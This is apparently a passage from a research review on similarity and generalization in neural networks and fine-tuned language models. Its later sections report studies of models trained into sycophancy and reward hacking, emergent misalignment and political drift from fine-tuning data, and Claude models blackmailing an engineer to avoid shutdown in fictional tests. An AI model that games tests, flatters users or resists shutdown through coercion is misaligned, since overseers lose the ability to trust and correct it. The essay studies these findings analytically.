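These results fit the theory only loosely. The theory puts the low point at 50% agreement, but the statistical test put it at the networks' average agreement, whatever that was. Networks of the same design also tended to cluster. One family, BEiT, agreed very little with people yet learned well from few examples, but this could have causes other than reversed answers. Agreement with people accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from one example.

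Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, provide stronger evidence because they changed networks' metrics and compared each network before and after. They adjusted a large pretrained network to match a fairly small set of human choices about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then had it label many more sets of three pictures and fine-tuned other networks on those labels. One of these networks had placed lizards near plants with similar colours and textures, but after fine-tuning it placed them near other animals.

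After one example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons and more than doubled in one. Some of the gain may have come from the large network's general knowledge rather than from people's judgements. The tests also measured how well networks classify photographs, and a robot could learn quickly from one labelled cup but still break the tie between colour and size differently from its owner.

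### Whose judgement, and about what?

People don't all have the same metric. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that people agreed on the odd one out 62% of the time when the pictures came from broadly different categories, compared with 33% for guessing. They agreed 66% of the time on fine distinctions within a category and 89% on where one category ended and another began. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that an average over many people may represent none of them. If one owner sorts cups by colour and another by size, averaging their attention weights gives colour and size equal weight, which neither owner does.

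SIRL addresses this problem by using the same features for everyone and learning each person's preferences separately. Its results for people whose answers were left out of training support this approach, but only for two features that the researchers had described to everyone. When people disagree about which features exist, the robot needs answers from its own user.

One person's similarity judgements also change with the question, as Tversky's countries showed. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the context an input to the metric. The similarity of embeddings x and y becomes xᵀA_c y, where A_c is a table of weights that a network computes from a context image c. Given a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe, a model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. With a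 picture of a deer as context, people and the new model pick the canoe. Adding context improved the model's accuracy by up to 15%.

Some of that improvement comes from how the researchers built the test. Participants had seen the context image surrounded by eight others and chosen the two most like it. The researchers then treated those two as a pair and an unchosen image as the odd one out, so a model that wasn't given the context image lacked information the participants had used. The method still shows that a metric can vary with context, but a robot's context would have to include the purpose of the task, which a picture may not show.

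Human similarity judgments can also be wrong for the task. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding and drug design as examples, where a network should follow physical laws instead of people's impressions. Human judgments are more likely to suit imitation, since the demonstrator has usually done the task successfully using their own sense of what matters. But the robot has a different body, and a person may handle a glass cup and a china cup the same way while a robot whose depth sensor sees through glass needs to treat them differently.

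Judgements also take a lot of effort to collect. Comparing every pair among 1,000 situations would take 499,500 answers. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, report that collecting 200 rankings of robot behaviour for one task took about a day. They instead used 20 rankings to adjust a pretrained vision network, which then generated artificial rankings for training the robot. This needed a fifth as much human data. However, they inferred similarity from which behaviours people preferred, so the metric is tied to one task, unlike SIRL's.

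Learning a human-like similarity metric may not always require collecting people's similarity judgements. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes a network trained to sort pictures into just eight broad classes. The classes came from CLIP, a model that had learned to match pictures with text. The network agreed with people's similarity judgements better than every pretrained model in the comparison, many of which had trained on far more data.

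### Asking a language model instead of a person

The easiest substitute for human judgement is to ask a language model what people would think. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models' moral ratings shift when a small change in wording greatly changes the meaning. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and altered a few words in each, sometimes a single letter. Each of 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. The table gives average ratings before and after the change.

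| Scenario and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its *owner* → *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

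Each model's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's on the original scenarios, but only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. The alterations changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama-3.1-70b and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Testing only the original scenarios would have made all four models look like excellent substitutes for people.

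People disagreed more about many of the altered scenarios, but with nearly 200 raters for each version, this can't explain such large gaps between the averages. Some participants may have missed changes too, since the average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection was 1.76.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize by similarity of text instead of meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants. Their results support this best for the two GPT models. If a model overlooks the changes, its ratings of the original and altered versions should correlate more strongly than people's, which had a correlation of 0.54. The correlations for Llama (0.80) and Centaur (0.83) were higher, but not significantly so after correction for the number of tests. A second test found that the changes affected these two models differently from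 people. The variation between models suggests that insensitivity to meaning is a matter of degree and not a fixed property of language models.

All four models are old by late 2026, and GPT-4o-mini was small even when new, so the study is weak evidence about current models. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two somewhat newer models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different task, picking the odd one out of three pictures. Both models did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better pretrained vision networks, but clearly worse than networks fine-tuned on human-like judgements. Running the 30 scenarios on a current model would be easy, but they have been public since 2025 and may be in its training data. A fairer test would use new pairs, including some from the robot's own task, such as "put away the cup with the crack" and "put away the cup with the cat".

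## How far fine-tuned behaviour spreads in language models

Researchers measure how far a newly learned behaviour spreads by fine-tuning a language model on answers to one kind of prompt and then testing it on other kinds. The model's similarity ratings show how it compares situations when asked, but they may not predict this spread.

Fine-tuning on example answers is behaviour cloning in which the prompt is the situation and the example answer is the demonstrated action. Several groups have measured generalization gradients for this kind of imitation, varying topics, stories or instructions where Guttman and Kalish varied wavelength.

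### Sixty-four programming problems

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measured how far learning spreads from individual programming problems. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that reasons before it answers, on 64 competition problems, each with step-by-step reasoning and a Python solution. They prepared four variants of every problem, each sharing less with the original than the one before. The first is the same problem, but the solution must be in C++ instead of Python. The second is the same task with a new story. For example, in one original the task is to decide whether a girl can cross a maze as its cells turn to lava and back, and in its variant the task is to decide whether a trolley can reach a depot as sections of railway close and reopen. The same program solves both. The third variant is a different problem from the same family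 of algorithms, and the fourth is an unrelated problem.

They also trained the model by reinforcement learning on the same 64 problems. The model wrote its own solutions, and the reward depended only on whether a program passed all the tests. A model that has learned more usually also generalizes more, so they saved copies of each model during training and compared copies that solved the original problems about equally often. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

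| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Same problem in C++ | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Same task, new story | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Same family of algorithms | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Unrelated problem | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Imitation raised the score by 0.20 on the same problem in C++, but didn't raise it once the story changed. Reinforcement learning raised it by 0.38 in C++ and by 0.14 with the changed story (the table's figures are rounded). The small losses from imitation in the last two rows could be noise, since the paper gives the untrained model's score on unrelated problems as 0.22 in one place and 0.19 in another.

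Another language model sorted the failed attempts by cause, and one cause was choosing the wrong kind of algorithm. On the original problems, imitation reduced such failures from 116 to 62, and reinforcement learning reduced them to 44. On the retold problems, the untrained model had 177, the imitator 172 and the reinforcement learner 125. The imitator had apparently learned which algorithm went with which story. It could use the story as a shortcut because no demonstration separated the story from the real reason for the solution.

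Reinforcement learning used the same stories, so the stories alone can't explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from who wrote the solutions. Zhang and colleagues had the model generate its own solutions, kept the correct ones and trained it to imitate those. At the same level of recall, the model scored 0.31 on problems from the same family and 0.33 on unrelated ones, almost as high as with reinforcement learning. The effect of imitating solutions by a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, spread even less than the effect of imitating the reference solutions.

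Imitating its own solutions did not help the model on problems closer to the original ones, where it scored 0.40 in C++ and 0.31 with a new story. The C++ result casts doubt on one of the paper's explanations. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap in C++ between the imitator and the reinforcement learner mainly to programs that failed to compile, which made up 17.6% of the imitator's attempts and 5.5% of the reinforcement learner's. But only 6.8% of the self-imitating model's attempts failed to compile, and it still solved no more of the C++ problems than the ordinary imitator.

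A second model, based on Llama, gave the same ordering with smaller gains. With 256 training problems instead of 64, reinforcement learning kept its advantage on the near tests but not on the two most distant ones.

The experiment's designers chose the distances, which rank problems by similarity but don't measure how far apart they are. The results therefore can't show whether the gradient is exponential, as Shepard's law would require. The model may also rank the problems differently than the designers did. Neither method did better on problems from the same family than on unrelated ones, so sharing a family of algorithms may have little or no effect on how similar two problems are for this model.

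A further test suggests that even a single pair of problems has no fixed distance between them. Zhang and colleagues put the solved original in the prompt instead of training the model on it, and success on the retold problem rose from 0.29 to 0.63. The model could apply the maze's program to the railway problem when both texts were in the prompt, but training on the maze did not help it with the railway.

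### Contexts near the default and far from it

Companies usually put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before a chatbot's conversation with a user. Fine-tuning often uses a single system prompt, and what the model learns under it may or may not appear under others. For example, OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona, and its chatbot later mentioned goblins in conversations where they were irrelevant.

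In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict how far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads. They taught models four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong answers (sycophancy), and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem (reward hacking). They trained each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, including "You are a helpful assistant", descriptions of an amnesiac and a merchant, and a string of random characters. Training two base models on each combination of behaviour and prompt produced 120 fine-tuned models.

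One measure of how narrowly a behaviour spreads is its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other system prompts. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and in an average of 20% under the others has a narrowness of 40 percentage points.

The researchers measured distance in the models before fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through each model under each system prompt and averaged its internal activations at the last token of the input. They did the same with no system prompt, to represent the model's default persona. They defined distance as one minus the cosine between the two averages. The further a training prompt was from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour spread. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama.

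Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences the model in every context. In their account, training near the default changes this shared part, so the behaviour appears everywhere, while training far from it changes something local. But the correlation may have a simpler explanation. Suppose five contexts lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with the default at 0. The average distance to the other four is 1.5 from the default and 2.5 from either end. If behaviour follows an ordinary gradient, spreading less to more distant contexts, then behaviour learned at the ends would spread less because the default is in the middle, even without a shared persona.

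Other evidence favours the shared persona. The researchers replaced some of the fine-tuned models' activations with those of the model before fine-tuning. In models whose behaviour spread widely, the behaviour weakened most when they replaced activations at the tokens that introduce the assistant's answer, which are the same in every context. In models whose behaviour stayed narrow, replacing activations at the system prompt weakened it most.

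They also changed the distance deliberately. They first trained a model under a "playful mentor" prompt to answer web texts either as it would with no system prompt or as it would under another persona. Then they taught it one of the behaviours under the same prompt. The table gives the narrowness of each behaviour in points.

| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
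|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor made like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful mentor made like an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Two unrelated personas made alike | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Removing nearly all of the distance made sycophancy and reward hacking spread almost everywhere, which is better evidence than the correlation. But the goblins still appeared mostly under the playful mentor prompt. In the control (the last row), the distance hardly changed, yet sycophancy became 9 points less narrow and reward hacking 7.5 points more narrow, so differences of that size are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues treat the distance as a guide to which contexts will give wider spread, not to how wide it will be.

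Negative examples had a larger effect on how far the goblin mentions spread. When Qwen was trained to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. The researchers then added training examples that had no system prompt and used the model's original answers, without goblins. The rates became 63% and 4%, although most of the other prompts appeared in neither set of examples. Similarly, Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons responded differently to different pitches only after they had experienced periods of silence without food.

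### Spread along an unexpected dimension

Some fine-tuned behaviour spreads to topics that seem unrelated to the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws, and the models began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

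An insecure program is a harmful answer to someone who wanted a working one, which makes it similar to bad advice of any kind. The result would be surprising if topic determined distance, because a question about code is far from a question about marriage. The educational version kept the flawed code but removed the harm, and the spread stopped, so these models were probably generalizing along the dimension of harm rather than code.

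Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, cite a related result, known as "weird generalization", in which training on outdated bird names shifted a model's apparent identity. As with the two cups, a model can fit these examples in two ways, by learning old names for birds or by answering as somebody from the nineteenth century would.

Their own experiment used plainly harmless answers. They wrote 200 economics questions and prepared three sets of answers in dry academic prose. One set leaned right, favouring free markets and low public spending, one leaned left, and one was balanced. They used keyword filters and their own reading to check that the answers stayed on economics. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

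The researchers tested the copies on topics such as criminal justice, medicine and moral reasoning, on everyday choices such as holidays and food, and on control questions with no obvious politics, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. A language model scored the political lean of every answer, and the researchers subtracted the original GPT-4.1's average score. On most topics, the copy trained on right-leaning answers moved right and the copy trained on left-leaning answers moved left. The shifts were largest on political topics, smaller on everyday choices and close to zero on the control questions. A multiple-choice version, which didn't need a model to score the answers, showed the same pattern. The copies' accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original's, so the training had not simply damaged them.

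To test whether the original model already connected these topics, the researchers put five of the training answers in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Its answers shifted in the same direction, but less. The model had therefore learned to connect views on taxes with views on prisons in earlier training, presumably because the two go together in what people write. In a similar result from Mehri and Schütze's invented novel, a model that learned emblems for cities generalized according to groupings it already had.

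The right-leaning copy also became more extreme. Its average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on 85 prompts that invited far-right opinions, and by about as much, from 0.11 to 0.31, on 85 prompts that invited far-left opinions. A model that had only become more right-wing should not score higher on the far-left prompts. Perhaps the copy had also learned to argue at length for whatever position a question suggested. But it also produced extreme content when the question barely invited it, in 28% of its answers to open questions such as "What do you think about [group]?", where the original model produced none.

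Tone also affected the spread. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in ordinary chatbot style without changing the content, the shifts became smaller. In a separate experiment on food safety, they trained a model on accurate answers written in the voice of a wellness magazine. Its score for pushing back on prompts that expressed dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

This seems to conflict with the persona results, in which training close to the default spread further. But Zhao and colleagues varied the system prompt and kept the answers fixed, while Graham and colleagues varied the answers. The model already assigns fairly high probability to answers in its usual style, so the prediction gap is smaller and training changes the model less. That could explain the weaker shift, though nobody has tested it on these data.

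Adding ordinary data does not reliably prevent this kind of spread. The shifts survived when Graham and colleagues mixed in generic examples, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect. In one of its experiments, which again uses bird names, prompts that begin with the name Michael get archaic names, while prompts that begin with James or Alice get modern ones. Clean examples like these serve as negative examples, which could make a model attend more to whatever distinguishes the archaic answers. Whether this helps depends on which distinctions the engineer wants the model to learn.

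### Predicting one domain from another

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether such spread follows a rule. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and tested them on other subjects, including cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. They also trained models to be sycophantic about legal or medical questions. For each combination, they tried many settings, such as different learning rates and amounts of data, and compared how often the behaviour appeared in the trained domain and in another.

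The two rates followed a simple relation,

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain).

Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. With a medical rate of 84%, the home-repair rate would be 50%, and with a medical rate of 98%, it would be 69%.

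For medicine and home repairs, a single line explained 97% of the variance across models and settings, and in each of the 14 main comparisons a single line explained at least 90%. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was an outlier, with a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

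Most training settings changed how much unsafe advice a model learned and how far it spread, but not the relationship between the two. A lower learning rate or a shorter training run reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the advice. Further training of Shepard and Kannappan's simulated network similarly raised its whole generalisation gradient without changing the shape.

The slope depended on which layers were trained. From medicine to home repairs, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. The neural tangent kernel gives a reason to expect some difference, because it compares gradients only over the trainable weights, but it does not by itself explain why training later layers should produce less spread. Sycophancy, however, appeared about as often in new domains as in the trained one, whichever layers were trained.

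An engineer could use these lines to estimate how a new model will behave on home repairs from its behaviour on medical questions, but somebody has to fit each line first, using models tested in both domains. The method doesn't show beforehand which domains are close, so nobody could have used it to predict that economics answers could affect opinions about prisons.

### Practice on the test and advice about dilemmas

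Developers sometimes want a behaviour to spread as far as possible. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios, where they had, for example, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They conclude that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chats. Its effects did not carry over well to scenarios in which the model used tools and acted on its own. The effects also depended on the AI's name, since in one test Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude.

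The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to those in the tests, in which the AI had a goal and an unethical way to reach it. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

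The researchers then tried examples that looked much less like the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The AI has no tools and no decision of its own to make. This set reduced misbehaviour on the tests about as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios did, though it was about one twenty-eighth the size. The resulting model also did best in the audits.

The type of situation alone did not produce this effect. Claude wrote the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Both versions had the same kind of dilemmas, so the distance between training and test situations can't explain why one carried over and the other barely did.

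Kutasov and colleagues think that the good answers taught the reasons for acting well. Refusing to blackmail an engineer is consistent with both a rule against blackmail in stories about shutdowns and a general commitment to honesty. An answer that explains the refusal makes the second reading more likely. Similarly, Dai and colleagues' robots learned more from demonstrators who named the objects that mattered. But the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, and the experiment does not separate those improvements from the effect of giving reasons.

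Training examples can improve behaviour even when they do not look like conversations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Variety also helped. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chats made test results improve faster during reinforcement learning, even though the tools were of no use in those chats. The Bayesian account that yields the size principle predicts this kind of effect, because more varied examples justify wider generalization.

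All these results come from one company's models and tests, and most come from models that are now old. Even so, the comparison between the rewritten and unrewritten advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that training should look as much like the test as possible.

### One distance or several?

The closeness of text embeddings, the simplest candidate for a common measure of distance, does badly. Zhang and colleagues used embeddings to search for the original of each retold programming problem and found it only 47.5% of the time, while a language model that read all 64 originals always found it. Close embeddings don't guarantee any transfer either. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes a direct test with the model Olmo 3.

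In a 2026 paper, training a model on reworded benchmark questions raised its scores on that benchmark, even on questions whose rewordings it had not seen, but training on texts that merely had similar embeddings to the questions did not raise scores. Training on the rewordings usually didn't help on a second benchmark from a similar field, though one set of programming questions was an exception.

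A distance that ignores surface wording can do better. In *Similarity All The Way Up*, Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) compared language models' representations of 38 Indo-European languages with a family tree based on shared vocabulary. Models broadly recovered the tree, and some grouped Hindi with Urdu although the two use different scripts. On two of three measures, models that matched the tree more closely also did better at a reasoning task across languages. The comparison covered only eight fairly old models, and training on many languages could have improved both the match and the scores.

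Distance from the default persona helps explain how far behaviours spread across system prompts, but it can't be the whole explanation. Under the playful mentor prompt, the goblins spread much less than sycophancy or reward hacking did, although the distance was the same for all three. Some of this difference may come from the measure, which doesn't subtract how often the untrained model already behaved that way. But Mukherjee and colleagues also found that some behaviours spread further than others, with sycophancy spreading almost completely from medical questions to other subjects and unsafe advice only partly.

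Two prompts can therefore be close for one behaviour and far apart for another. Goodman complained that "similar" means little until we say in what respect, and here the behaviour helps to supply the respect, in a form that researchers can measure. A single number for each pair of prompts cannot capture this. The neural tangent kernel can, because it has an entry for every pair of outputs as well as every pair of inputs. It could in principle cover programming, politics and ethical advice with one formula, but it describes small training steps, and the experiments on these subjects did not measure it.

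Any measure of similarity that predicts how far fine-tuned behaviour spreads would be specific to a particular network. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model, saved at different points in its pretraining, on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared ten versions of a small model that differed only in the random seed for pretraining. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, cities and countries, their success rates at combining two separately learned facts ranged from 30% to 54%. Training one version to match another's internal representations raised its score from 28% to around 50%, so the difference lay at least partly in those representations.

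Developers can also change the similarity metric on purpose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models should have, after pretraining but before fine-tuning on example answers. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.
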